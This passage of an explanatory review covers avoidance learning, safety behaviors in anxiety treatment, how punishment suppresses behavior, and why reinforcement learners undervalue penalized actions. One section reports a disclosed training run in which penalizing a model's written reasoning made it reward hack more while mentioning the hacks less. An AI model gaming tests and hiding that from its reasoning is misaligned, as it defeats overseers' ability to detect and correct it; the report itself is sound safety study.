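| 5 | −0.59 | −0.32 | +0.27 |
| 10 | −0.35 | −0.37 | +0.32 |
| 20 | −0.12 | −0.25 | +0.20 |
| 40 | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.01 |
| 50 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

The critic's rating of the moment of the shock rises on every trial, but its rating of the darkness falls for the first nine, because the darkness now leads to a moment that the critic still rates as very bad. This early fall matches the return of fear in Solomon, Kamin and Wynne's blocked dogs. A dog released after five or ten trials would therefore find jumping more rewarding than before the block. A jump gives a negative prediction error only after about 43 trials.

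A shorter block can still help. Without any block, the dog needed 28 harmless trials of staying before staying gave a positive error, so after 20 blocked trials it would need only eight more. Staying once would also be much less punishing than before, so a single hesitation would no longer send the dog straight back to prompt jumping.

In their 2008 simulation, Moutoussis and colleagues obtained a similar result with their six-state model. They made jumping impossible for a limited number of trials and then allowed it again. The block weakened the negative values of the later states without returning them to zero, so the agent sometimes waited longer before jumping. Its late jumps then corrected the remaining values, until it stopped jumping.

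In this account, the therapist or experimenter only has to block the response until the learner resumes collecting its own evidence. The block will fail if the learner goes back to responding promptly before the values have improved enough. This could explain why a brief block sometimes has no lasting effect while a somewhat longer one leads to full recovery. But the simulated agent has an advantage that many patients lack, because jumping carries a penalty and it gains a little by waiting. A person whose ritual feels almost effortless has less reason to hesitate.

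### Treating obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder have distressing thoughts, such as that their hands carry a deadly germ, and perform rituals to prevent the harm they fear. In *Modification of expectations in cases with obsessional rituals* (1966), the London psychologist Victor Meyer described a treatment in which hospital staff kept patients from performing their rituals, in one case by turning off the taps. His reasoning was close to the expectancy theory. He thought patients who couldn't wash would find out that nothing terrible followed. Ten of his first 15 patients improved greatly, and only two had relapsed some years later.

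The modern version is exposure with response prevention, which Moutoussis and colleagues describe as the first-line treatment for adults with the disorder in England. Patients agree to enter a feared situation gradually, without doing what they would normally do there to prevent harm. Someone with a fear of germs might touch a door handle, then a bin, then a toilet seat, and not wash. Unlike the dogs, these patients are able to respond but choose not to. A therapist may never discuss the patient's beliefs directly, because the method changes them through experience. Susie's hour outside the coffee shop, by contrast, tested a belief she had put into words.

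Applied behavior analysts use a related method with children who refuse food. They keep presenting the food even when the child refuses it, and Dymond reports that decades of research show lasting reductions in refusal. The food is actually there and the child has to put up with it, so the method removes the benefit of refusing and doesn't need to correct a false belief.

Randomized trials support exposure with response prevention for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Reid and colleagues combined 36 trials with about 2,000 patients and found that therapy including this treatment outperformed the comparison conditions by 0.74 standard deviations. This means the average treated patient did better than about 77 percent of patients in the comparison groups. The advantage was much smaller when the comparison was another active treatment.

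In a 2005 trial led by Edna Foa, 62 percent of patients responded to the therapy, 42 percent to the drug clomipramine and 8 percent to a placebo. Among responders, 12 percent of those who had received the therapy, with or without the drug, relapsed within 12 weeks of stopping treatment, compared with 45 percent of those who had received only the drug. The groups were small, but the difference fits the idea that the therapy taught patients something while the drug mostly suppressed their symptoms.

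### Why extinguished fear comes back

Many patients relapse, and so do laboratory animals. In 1979 Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles taught rats to fear a signal by pairing it with shocks in one box, then extinguished that fear in a different box. When the rats heard the signal again in the first box, they were afraid. Psychologists call this renewal. Fear can also return with time alone, or after a single shock without the signal.

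According to Bouton, extinction adds a second memory, that the signal comes without a shock, rather than erasing what the animal learned first. Which memory the animal retrieves depends on the context, which can include the place, the time since extinction and perhaps the animal's internal state. The first memory generalizes widely, but the second works best where the animal learned it.

On this view, the glass in Solomon, Kamin and Wynne's experiment was a context. The passage of time between extinction sessions may also have restored the older memory in the Wistar-Kyoto rats. Place also affected people with a fear of spiders in a 2002 study by Mystkowski, Craske and Echiverri. More of their fear returned when the researchers tested them in a different place from where they were treated.

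For avoidance, the most important change of context may be that the response becomes available again. Dymond describes an experiment by Vervliet and Indekeu in which volunteers learned to avoid a shock. The experimenters then presented the warning signal without the shock and prevented the response, either by telling volunteers it was unavailable or by removing its on-screen cue. When the volunteers could respond again, their fear ratings rose and they resumed avoiding the shock. A later study from the same laboratory found that avoidance did not recover, but the researchers had not recorded whether people still tried to respond during extinction. Dymond recommends recording this throughout, partly because patients in therapy may go on protecting themselves in small ways that a therapist doesn't notice.

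Moutoussis and colleagues propose a similar explanation, which they call overaccommodation, for patients who learn in therapy but don't improve in daily life. A patient who touches a bin in the clinic and comes to no harm could conclude that bins are safe, or only that they are safe in clinics with a therapist present. The second conclusion fits the evidence just as well and leaves the patient's fear of the bin at home unchanged.

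Researchers have tried to make extinction less dependent on context. In one method, a harmless surprise, such as a tone, follows the signal so that the new memory has something definite in it. Krypotos and Engelhard found in 2018 that this worked about as well as ordinary response prevention. In other experiments, people's fear of the signal extinguished more thoroughly when they received occasional shocks during extinction, apart from the signal. Timing seems to matter, because in an experiment by Boeke and colleagues, volunteers who received unavoidable shocks sweated more at both old and new threats than volunteers whose shocks had stopped.

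Haesens and Vervliet changed people's reaction to the shock. Their volunteers received shocks alone, in a second context, until they were used to them. Back in the original context, they again expected a shock after the danger signal, but the signal no longer made them sweat. The experiment did not include an avoidance response, so it did not test whether people would still try to prevent a shock that they expect but no longer mind.

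## Safety behaviors in anxiety disorders

Safety behaviors are acts a person performs within a feared situation to prevent the feared outcome. A man who dreads panicking on planes may fly with a tranquilizer in his pocket that he never swallows. A woman with panic attacks sits down at the first sign of dizziness so that she won't faint. Someone with social anxiety fills every pause in a conversation so that nobody will notice their nerves. Patients can keep protecting themselves in these ways even while facing what they fear in exposure therapy.

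Safety behavior is a kind of active avoidance, but unlike the dogs' jump, it leaves the warning signal on. Labrenz, Woud and colleagues (2022), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, distinguish it from staying out of the situation because the two need different treatment. Patients who stay away have to start approaching the situation, while those already in it, such as someone with chronic back pain who lifts suitcases only with tightly tensed muscles, have to change what they do there.

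Safety behaviors are hard to classify. Telch and Lancaster note in *Is There Room for Safety Behaviors in Exposure Therapy for Anxiety Disorders?* that researchers have no generally accepted scheme, although some have tried to group the behaviors statistically. Each behavior depends on the threat the person perceives, so people may use the same act to try to prevent different things, such as fainting or embarrassment.

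### Why surviving a panic attack doesn't help

People with panic disorder have sudden attacks of intense fear, and often take the pounding heart or dizziness as a sign that they are about to die or collapse. A patient may have had several hundred attacks without ever collapsing. Unlike Solomon and Wynne's dogs, she has stayed through the whole warning signal many times, so two-factor theory predicts that her fear would have extinguished long ago.

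The British psychologist Paul Salkovskis (1991) argued in *The Importance of Behaviour in the Maintenance of Anxiety and Panic* that safety behavior follows logically from what the person believes. If she thinks she is about to faint, sitting down is sensible. When she doesn't faint, she concludes that she sat down just in time. After hundreds of attacks, she has learned only what happens when she sits down. The feared outcome is usually something like death or humiliation, so she is unlikely to go without protection to test her belief.

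If Salkovskis is right, people's safety behaviors should match the particular disaster they fear. Someone who expects to faint might hold on to a railing, and someone who expects a heart attack might rest. Salkovskis, Clark and Gelder (1996), in *Cognition-behaviour links in the persistence of panic*, found this pattern in 147 panic patients. But the same pattern would appear if safety behaviors were a harmless result of the fear.

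Oxford researchers asked some patients with panic disorder and agoraphobia (a fear of places that are hard to leave) to stop their safety behaviors during 15 minutes in a feared situation, while others kept them up. When the patients repeated a test of their fear within two days, those who had stopped were less anxious, and their belief that disaster would strike had weakened more. This is good evidence that safety behaviors help to maintain the belief, at least over two days.

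### Protection from extinction

Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, reproduced the effect in volunteers without an anxiety disorder. They first paired neutral signals with electric shocks and trained the volunteers to press a button that prevented the shock. They then repeatedly presented one of the feared signals without shock. The experimental group could press the button during this phase, but the control group could not. Finally, both groups saw the signal with no button available.

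In that last phase, the control group's expectation of a shock had largely faded and they sweated less at the signal, which is ordinary extinction. The experimental group still expected a shock and sweated strongly. Having a protective response available had kept these volunteers from learning that the signal was now harmless, an effect Lovibond and colleagues called protection from extinction.

In experiments of this kind, the button cancels the shock without ending the signal, so the groups differ little in how much harmless exposure they get. Two-factor theory therefore has trouble explaining the result, while the expectancy theory predicts it. But the final test was a change only for the experimental group, which had just lost the button, since the control group had never had it during extinction. As in Bouton's renewal experiments, fear may have returned because the situation had changed.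 In that case, the volunteers had learned only that the signal was harmless while the button was there.

Van Uijen and colleagues (2018), in *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?*, compared safety behaviors that ruled out a threat with ones that only reduced it. In both experiments, volunteers who could rule out the threat did not learn that it had gone. This matters for patients because many safety behaviors offer only partial protection. For example, someone who believes a pill will make a panic attack milder can still find out whether the attack comes.

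### Letting people choose how much protection they want

Alex Wong and Andre Pittig studied partial protection in *A dimensional measure of safety behavior*. Each time a signal appeared, their 100 volunteers chose a level of protection on a scale from 0 to 100. A setting of 70 reduced the chance of a shock after the danger signal from 100 to 30 percent. Half of the volunteers could earn up to 4 cents per trial but lost money in proportion to the protection they chose, so a setting of 60 left them with 1.6 cents. The experimenters then stopped the shocks without telling the volunteers. After 12 more presentations of each signal, they removed the scale and asked the volunteers how strongly they expected a shock.

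The paid volunteers protected themselves less. They expected shocks at first, but less and less over the 12 presentations. The unpaid volunteers kept the protection scale high and expected few shocks from the start, apparently because they relied on it. They should therefore have become much more worried than the paid group when the scale disappeared.

Both groups became more worried by about the same amount. From the last extinction trial to the first test trial, the gap between volunteers' ratings of the danger signal and of a harmless one widened by about 45 points out of 100. The increase was about 11 points smaller in the paid group, which could easily have been chance. Wong and Pittig suspected that 4 cents was too little for some people, so they repeated the experiment with another 100 volunteers and matched each person's reward to the amount they had said they would pay to avoid a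 shock. This time the paid group's increase was 8 points smaller than the other group's, again within the range of chance.

Wong and Pittig suggest several reasons. Paid volunteers could still protect themselves a little, so they could credit that protection for some of the missing shocks. Removing the scale changed the situation for both groups, which may have brought back their fear. Some paid volunteers may have earned their money by taking risks only with the harmless signal. In the second experiment, some may have thought the question about paying referred to their own money, and named too low a figure.

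The experiments may also have been too small. Pooling the two results gives an increase about 9 points smaller in the paid groups, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so there could be no difference or a fairly large one. In both experiments, people who protected themselves more on the last extinction trial expected more shocks once the scale was gone. The gap between ratings for the signals would be some 23 to 29 points wider for a volunteer using full protection than for one using none. But people who protect themselves more may have been more worried all along, and the relationship appeared only in the ratings, not in sweating.

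Unpaid volunteers also set the scale fairly high for the harmless signal, although they had rated it safe. Wong and Pittig call this a "why not" strategy, since protection had no downside. Some patients may carry a pill for the same reason, for years after they have stopped being very afraid.

### Should patients give them up at once?

Many therapists tell patients to drop all safety behaviors during exposure, for the reason Salkovskis gave. In 2008, Stanley Rachman, Adam Radomsky and Roz Shafran argued for "judicious use", in which a patient might keep some protection early in treatment and give it up later. Some patients find exposure so frightening that they refuse it or quit, but they might accept it with some protection, such as wearing gloves to hold a spider.

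For *Utilization of different types of safety behavior* (2026), Im Brahm, Heinig and colleagues collected 7,301 worksheets that 639 patients had filled in after exposure exercises. Although their therapists had told them not to, about half of the patients used a safety behavior in their first exercise, most often a mental one. Use declined as treatment went on, and patients who used safety behaviors more frequently improved less. But they also tended to be more frightened, so their fear could explain both the behavior and the poorer result. *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD* (2021), a systematic review, describes a similar study by Hedtke and colleagues, in which children who looked for exits or kept asking for reassurance during exposure improved less, with a medium-sized effect. Greater fear could explain this result too.

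Salkovskis's own group has been trying a version of judicious use. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of a focused CBT training for panic disorder*, Aslam, Jenkin and colleagues (2025) tested a short treatment in Britain's public health service. For patients with prominent safety behaviors, it includes "approach-supporting behaviors," which are meant to help them enter a situation and find out what happens. They randomly assigned patients to this treatment or the usual one, a design that can't isolate the effect of the approach-supporting behaviors from the rest of the treatment.

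In an American trial, researchers randomly assigned 60 adults who were very afraid of spiders to four sessions of exposure, either without safety behaviors or with judicious use of them. Participants improved greatly on every measure. With 30 people in each group, however, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate disadvantage of judicious use.

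Meta-analysis can pick up smaller differences by combining trials. Lancaster (2017), in *A Multi-method Investigation of the Acquisition and Treatment of Pathological Fear*, analyzed trials that removed safety behaviors separately from trials that added them. Removing them improved the results of exposure, while adding them worsened the results only under some conditions, such as in treating specific phobias. A 2016 meta-analysis led by Ann Meulders had found no convincing case for either removing or adding them. Blakey and Abramowitz (2016), in *The effects of safety behaviors during exposure therapy for anxiety*, called the research mixed but concluded that safety behaviors generally tend to interfere with exposure, and advised therapists to fade them out.

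Some experiments suggest that safety behaviors don't always undermine exposure. In one, people did a single exercise with a spider. Those who wore protective gear came closer to it, and the belief they were testing weakened more, but those without gear gained a greater sense of control. In a similar experiment with a live tarantula, the belief weakened equally in both groups. In other studies, feelings of contamination still declined in people who cleaned themselves during exposure to something they found contaminating.

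The difference may depend on what the protection keeps people from finding out. Gloves prevent a bite but don't stop a spider from leaping at someone's face, so a person who expects it to leap can learn that it doesn't. Taking away a patient's own safety behavior removes the one thing she believes has saved her, while gloves handed out by an experimenter may have nothing to do with her main fear. This explanation would fit Lancaster's results and those of van Uijen and colleagues, and it suggests that therapists should ask what a patient thinks would have happened without the protection.

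Labrenz and colleagues also cite evidence that safety behaviors make exposure more acceptable to patients, which is the practical argument for using them judiciously. But patients who rate a treatment as more acceptable won't necessarily stay in it longer. A therapist could reasonably accept slower learning to keep a patient who would otherwise leave. The evidence favors exposure without safety behaviors when the patient is willing.

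### Can protection make a fear grow?

The argument that occasional lapses should slowly end avoidance applies to safety behaviors too. Moutoussis and colleagues think these behaviors can explain why a false belief fades slowly, but not why it persists unchanged or gets stronger. If a woman who panics in a checkout line has nowhere to sit and doesn't faint, she should learn a little, then protect herself a little less, and so learn faster.

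Suppose a patient has 100 panic attacks a year and sits down in 95 of them to avoid collapsing. She starts out 99 percent sure that she is prone to collapse, which she thinks would make her collapse in half of the attacks she spends standing. If she stands through the other five attacks in the first year without collapsing, her belief that she is safe should rise from 1 percent to 24 percent. Five more in the second year should raise it to 91 percent. Many patients stay afraid for much longer than two years.

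Salkovskis's safety behaviors don't resolve this objection, because they only increase the number of protected trials. But protection could strengthen a fear in other ways. Van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues (2022), in *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs*, studied people who protected themselves against something harmless. These people may take their own precautions as a sign of danger, like the person who always crosses the street to avoid a certain house. Volunteers might also reasonably infer danger from the experiment, since a researcher who offers protection seems to be hinting that they will need it. Some safety behaviors also cause what they are meant to prevent. A man who grips his glass hard to hide his trembling hand may make it tremble more.

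Moutoussis and colleagues prefer their near-miss explanation, which doesn't depend on protection. A person can feel she had a narrow escape without even entering the situation, by reasoning that if she was so afraid, something terrible must almost have happened. But near misses alone would not be enough, since a gambler who needed a six and kept rolling fives would eventually notice that a five doesn't predict the next roll. So Moutoussis and colleagues add a second process, "counterfactual gating," which is the step that breaks Bayes' rule. Anxious people concentrate so heavily on the worst case that they give the harmless explanation no credit when things go well.

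But fear might grow without any such violation. The argument from Bayes' rule treats all harmless outcomes alike, but a patient may notice more than whether she survived. Suppose a woman is 90 percent sure that her heart is healthy. One day it pounds violently on the stairs and then settles. She thinks a healthy heart would do this on one climb in ten, and a weak heart, without failing, on four in ten. By Bayes' rule, her confidence falls to 69 percent, then to 36 percent after a second episode and 12 percent after a third, although nothing bad has happened to her. She has reasoned correctly from a false idea of what healthy hearts do. Cognitive therapists work on ideas like this when they deliberately bring on panic sensations in the clinic, so that patients can learn that they are harmless.

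Gambling studies provide some evidence that near misses affect learning. Losses that come close to a win keep people gambling, and they activate the ventral striatum and the dopamine-releasing midbrain much as monetary wins do. Moutoussis and colleagues propose reversing an existing slot-machine experiment, so that a near miss means almost losing a large sum. They predict that the brain will respond to a narrow escape as it does to a real punishment. Volunteers would see enough narrow escapes to learn that these are no worse than clear escapes, and the researchers could then check whether anxiety-prone people have more trouble learning this. They expect people to differ most clearly when the game resembles something the patients worry about.

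## How punishment suppresses more than the punished act

A dog that jumps a barrier and a patient who sits down to avoid fainting both act to prevent harm. Punishment instead produces passive avoidance of the punished act and often suppresses other behavior too.

Suppose a rat gets a shock each time it presses a lever for food, but only while a tone is playing. It will probably press that lever less during the tone. It may also press a second lever less, or the same lever in another box, because these resemble the lever that brought the shocks. When the tone starts, it may crouch and stop grooming and exploring, because the tone has come before shocks. These drops in behavior that was never punished are called generalized suppression.

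### Stopping when the signal comes

Estes and Skinner found this reaction to the tone, called conditioned suppression, in 1941. In their procedure, the shock came at the end of the tone whatever the rat did. A rat that stopped pressing the lever lost food without preventing the shock, so this was not passive avoidance, although it looked much the same.

The usual score for this effect is the number of presses during the tone divided by the total presses before and during it, so 0.5 means that the rat ignored the tone. A rat that presses 30 times in the minute before a one-minute tone and 10 times during it has cut its rate by two-thirds. Its score is 10/40, or 0.25, which is easy to misread as a cut of half because it is half of 0.5.

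The score also doesn't reflect any suppression that has spread beyond the tone. If the same rat later presses 15 times in the minute before the tone and 5 times during it, it still scores 0.25, even though it now presses half as often as it used to when there is no tone. To detect a general drop, an experimenter has to compare the rat's pressing with its rate before any shocks.

### The act or the setting?

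William Estes asked in 1944 how much of the effect of punishment was conditioned suppression. A rat that gets a shock for pressing a lever also gets it in a particular box, so the rat could come to fear the box as it would a tone paired with shock.

Church describes two of Estes's experiments. Rats first learned to press a lever for food that became available at unpredictable times, about once a minute, which keeps rats pressing steadily. Then the food stopped. In one experiment, some rats got a severe shock for every press during a ten-minute session, and they pressed less than rats that got no shocks. In the other, the shocks came about every 30 seconds, but never during or just after a press. Those rats also pressed less, by a similar amount.

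This suggested that punishment frightens the animal without weakening the habit. Skinner had found something similar in 1938, when he slapped rats on the paw for pressing a lever. They pressed less for a while, then more than usual, and made about as many presses in total before quitting as rats he had not slapped. But Estes's own results did not all fit this pattern, since the rats he punished severely for ten minutes made fewer presses in total before they quit.

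A severe shock may also hide the difference between punishing an act and frightening the animal, because the rat hardly presses in either case. Church reviewed experiments that compared the two more closely. Hunt and Brady (1955) gave one group of rats a shock for every press during a three-minute signal. Another group got two shocks at the end of the signal, whatever they did.

| | Shock for each press during the signal | Shocks at the end of the signal |
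|---|---|---|
| Pressing during the signal | Almost none | Almost none |
| Pressing in sessions without the signal | Less suppressed | More suppressed |
| After the shocks ended | Recovered sooner | Stayed suppressed longer |
| What the rats did | Began to press and broke off | Crouched, froze and defecated |

Shocks stopped the pressing whether or not they depended on it, but those that did not depend on it suppressed more behavior for longer. Azrin (1956) found that pigeons pecked far less when shocks depended on pecking than when shocks came regardless. Annau and Kamin (1961) found that a shock of 0.28 milliamperes was too weak to produce conditioned suppression but strong enough to work as a punishment.

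None of the experiments that compared shocks that depended on pressing with shocks that did not gave both groups the same shocks at the same times. Pairing the rats, so that each press by one rat shocks both, would match the shocks, but Church explains how it could mislead. Suppose some rats quit after two shocks and others after six, whether or not the shocks follow their own presses. If the rat that controls the shocks needs six and its partner needs two, both will quit. If the controlling rat needs two and its partner needs six, the shocks stop after two and the partner keeps pressing. Over many pairs, the partners would press more, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it matters whether a shock follows a press.

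Another approach is to vary the delay between the act and the shock. In a 1959 experiment by Kamin, rats first learned to avoid shock by running between two compartments. Kamin then punished them for running, with shocks delayed by up to 40 seconds. The shorter the delay, the sooner they stopped running. But even rats shocked 40 seconds late stopped sooner than unpunished rats, which Kamin took as a sign of the shock's general emotional effect.

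Church concluded that a shock suppresses an act more when the shock depends on that act, but that signals previously paired with shocks can also suppress behavior by themselves.

### How far suppression spreads

Honig and Slivka (1964), in *Stimulus Generalization of the Effects of Punishment*, measured how the effects of punishment spread from one stimulus to others. They trained three pigeons to peck a key that lit up in seven colors, from blue-green (490 nanometers) to orange (610 nanometers). Once the birds were pecking about equally at every color, the experimenters gave them a brief shock for pecking at the middle one, a yellowish green (550 nanometers). Pecking still earned food at all seven colors.

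At first the birds pecked less at a broad range of colors. The drop was largest at the punished color and smaller at colors less similar to it, a pattern called a generalization gradient. The gradient became steeper with further sessions as the birds learned which colors were safe. They had a reason to keep pecking because food was still available at every color. When the shocks ended, pecking recovered at all the colors, and two of the three birds returned to pecking equally at each.

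Punishment sometimes increases unpunished behavior instead of suppressing it. Church cites experiments in which punishing responses to one stimulus reduced responses to others, and a 1962 experiment by Brethower and Reynolds in which it increased them, an effect called contrast. He thought researchers still had to work out when each effect would occur.

Suppression may also spread to new places less easily than the habit it suppresses. Neal Miller and his colleagues trained rats to run down an alley for food, then shocked them until they stopped. When they put the rats in a similar alley, the rats began running again. Miller inferred that the tendency to approach carried over to new places more readily than the tendency to avoid.

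Solomon thought the procedure had produced this result. The rats had practiced running the whole alley for food, but the shock near the goal had not taught them a particular way to escape. He proposed leaving the shock on until the rat ran all the way back to the start box, so that it would practice running away as much as running toward the food. He guessed that approach and avoidance would then spread about equally far.

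In people, avoidance can spread between things that don't look alike. Augustson and Dougher's volunteers learned to group symbols only from the word "correct" or "wrong" after each choice, according to Krypotos and colleagues. When one symbol in a group came with shocks, the volunteers also pressed a button to prevent shock for the others, whose only connection to the shocks was the grouping. They pressed less often for symbols grouped with one that came without shocks. Other researchers have since replicated the result.

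These volunteers pressed a button to prevent a shock, so the experiment shows how far a sense of danger can spread but doesn't directly measure suppression. Pressing the button also took almost no effort, so they had little reason to be selective about when they did it.

### What makes suppression last

Solomon reviewed experiments in which animals got shocks for doing something they had learned to do for food. The effect depended on the strength of the shock, which ranged from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes. The weakest shocks only aroused the animals or served as a cue. Stronger shocks suppressed the behavior briefly, and it then recovered completely. At higher levels the behavior never fully recovered, and at the highest it stopped altogether.

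In a 1962 experiment by Karsh, which Church describes, rats that ran down an alley for food got a shock at the goal. At 75 volts they ran as fast as before, at 150 they slowed down but kept running, and at 300 or 600 they stopped within a few trials. Solomon thought differences like these explained why psychologists disagreed about whether punishment worked. Prior experience matters too, since Miller found that rats were much less affected by a 335-volt shock if he had built up to it gradually in the same alley.

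Complete suppression may last for the same reason that Solomon and Wynne's dogs kept jumping, which is that the animal never finds out the shocks have ended. A rat that has only slowed down still presses the lever sometimes, so it can notice the change.

A rewarded alternative also makes suppression last, because the animal has less reason to try the punished act again. In 1943, Whiting and Mowrer rewarded rats for taking one route to food, then punished them for taking it. Once the rats had stopped, the experimenters opened a new route to the food, and the rats never went back to the old one. Solomon argued that with an alternative like this, even very mild punishment can have lasting effects. He compared this to housebreaking a dog, which works well as long as the dog can urinate outdoors without punishment. In most of the experiments where suppression was temporary, the animals had no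 other way to get food.

Solomon also reported what he called preliminary observations of puppies in his laboratory. The experimenters swatted them with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating pellets. He wrote that the puppies ate pellets eagerly but would starve themselves to death when they could get only horsemeat. He did not say how many puppies behaved this way, so this is much weaker evidence than the published experiments.

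Punishing animals for eating can have severe effects. In a 1950 experiment by Lichtenstein, ten dogs got a shock when they began to eat. They stopped eating after an average of 1.7 shocks and did not eat in the apparatus during three more days of testing. Three other dogs got the shock when the food appeared, before they had begun to eat, and did not develop this inhibition. Masserman found that cats would refuse food for months after a shock or a blast of air while eating. But cats could learn to start eating within five seconds of a shock that came before the food and signaled that it was available.

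The effects can also spread beyond eating. Masserman's monkeys, frightened by a toy snake during meals, developed tics, cried for long periods and showed odd sexual behavior. By contrast, Solomon described rats that got food for a correct turn in a maze and a shock for a wrong one. They were upset early in training but seemed eager to run once they had learned the correct turn. He guessed that severe disturbances often arise when experimenters punish eating or instinctive behavior without a signal that shows when it is safe. He suggested testing this by repeating Masserman's experiments with such a signal.

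### A penalty on a model's written reasoning

Penalties in model training can also suppress something other than the intended act. If a language model refused harmless prompts because they resemble harmful ones, the suppression would have spread too far. In a case Google disclosed in October 2026, the penalty suppressed mentions of the unwanted behavior more than the behavior itself.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Models in training can learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut, such as altering a test instead of fixing the program it checks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

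Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread. Terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent during the run, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in these terms.

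If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, from 100 to 126, the silent ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61 percent drop would then have come from the model writing less about the hacks it still discussed.

A model penalized for writing about a hack in its reasoning could avoid the penalty by hacking without writing about it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

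## Why reinforcement-learning agents undervalue penalized actions

Someone who has one bad meal at a new restaurant may never go back. If the meal was bad only by chance, they will keep underrating the restaurant, even though it was never dangerous and they aren't afraid of it, because they don't make the visits that would correct their impression. If the meal had been good by chance, they would have returned and soon found out that the restaurant was ordinary.

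Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. They wanted to explain why people and organizations often seem averse to risk and change. A firm that merely repeats what worked and drops what went badly will look cautious, because risky projects are the most likely to go badly at first.

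### An average that comes out too low

The bias can appear even if a learner keeps sampling an option. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) gives an example in which payoffs have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws two payoffs. If their average is positive, it draws ten more, and if not, it draws one more. It then averages all its draws.

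The first average is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its typical size is the same either way. But the later draws, which average 0, pull a positive first average toward 0 much more than a negative one.

| Start | Expected average of first two draws | Further draws | Weight of first two draws | Expected final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +0.56 | 10 | 2/12 | +0.09 |
| Bad | −0.56 | 1 | 2/3 | −0.38 |

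The two rows are equally likely, so the expected final average is halfway between their values, or −0.141 before rounding. Denrell reports that 58.7 percent of the final averages are negative. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias grows to −0.705.

Denrell then proves the result for payoffs of any distribution. If *u* is the true mean, *m* the average of the first draws and *w* their weight in the final average, then

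expected final average = u + Cov(m, w)

where Cov is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. If a better start always leads to more draws, *w* falls as *m* rises, and the final average is too low on average. If a worse start leads to more draws, it is too high. Denrell proves the same for a learner that moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new payoff, as reinforcement-learning agents commonly do.

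Bayesian learners treat a small sample as weak evidence, but in Denrell's example most of them still end up with estimates below the true average. The true means vary from option to option around 0, and the learner's prior reflects this. The average belief across all learners is exactly 0, but 53.4 percent of them end up below 0 when the payoffs have a variance of 1, and 57.7 percent do when the variance is 5. Learners with low estimates have seen few payoffs, so their estimates stay close to 0. Fewer learners have high estimates, but they have seen more payoffs and their estimates are more extreme, which balances the average.

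Denrell's learners always draw at least once more, and their bias disappears with enough further draws, but a learner that stops drawing never corrects it. *Predator or provider?*, a 2022 paper, simulated wild animals meeting people. Animals that gave more weight to their latest encounter were more likely to end up avoiding humans if any humans were dangerous. Once they avoided humans completely, they could not learn to stay. This helps the animals where hunters are common but harms them where most people are harmless.

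### Agents that store a value for each action

Many reinforcement-learning agents store an estimate of the reward for each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. Suppose an action used to bring a penalty of −1 and now brings a reward of 1, while the alternative always brings 0. If each try moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward the result, the estimate takes seven tries to rise from −1 to just above 0.

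An agent that always chooses the action with the highest estimate will never make those seven tries, but one that picks the penalized action at random on one step in a hundred will make them in about 700 steps. Each try teaches this kind of agent the same amount, however rare the action has become, so only the number of tries matters.

### Agents that adjust their probabilities directly

Policy-gradient methods adjust the agent's preferences in whatever direction raises its expected reward. The agent usually turns preferences into probabilities with the rule from the worked example of the dog, which programmers call softmax. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the expected update for a problem with a single state:

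change in preference = η × π(a) × A(a)

Here η is the learning rate, π(a) is the probability of the action, and A(a) is its advantage, or how much more reward it brings than the policy earns on average. The formula includes π(a) because the agent learns about an action only as often as it tries it. An action with a probability of 0.0001 therefore recovers ten thousand times more slowly than it would if the formula left out π(a).

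The table shows how long this takes when the formerly penalized action now pays 1, the only alternative pays 0, and η is 0.1.

| Probability of the better action at the start | Steps until it reaches 50 percent |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 70 |
| 0.01 | about 540 |
| 0.001 | about 5,100 |
| 0.0001 | about 50,000 |

Half of those 50,000 steps go into raising the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. In practice the agent learns from samples, so its progress is also uneven. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, there is about a 90 percent chance that 1,000 samples will not include the action. When the agent does try it, the odds of choosing it rise by about 22 percent, but recovery is slow because tries are rare.

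The same factor slows the fall. A penalty of 1 would also need about 50,000 steps to lower the action's probability from 0.5 to 0.0001, because the agent incurs the penalty less and less often. The formula alone therefore doesn't make penalties easier to learn than to unlearn. A lasting imbalance requires something that lowers the probability faster than the action's later advantage can raise it. A penalty of 10 would do this, because it needs only about 5,000 steps. In a neural network, penalties for similar actions could also lower the probability even if the agent never tries this one.

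### Getting stuck on the second-best action

An agent can become less likely to choose its best action even without penalties or bad luck. Mei and colleagues simulated an agent with three actions that gave rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and used the exact expected update on every step, with no sampling noise. The agent started with a 94 percent probability of choosing the worst action. When it started with 5 percent on the best action and 1 percent on the second-best, it was close to the best policy within 100 steps. With those two probabilities swapped, it took more than 7,000 steps to leave the second-best action.

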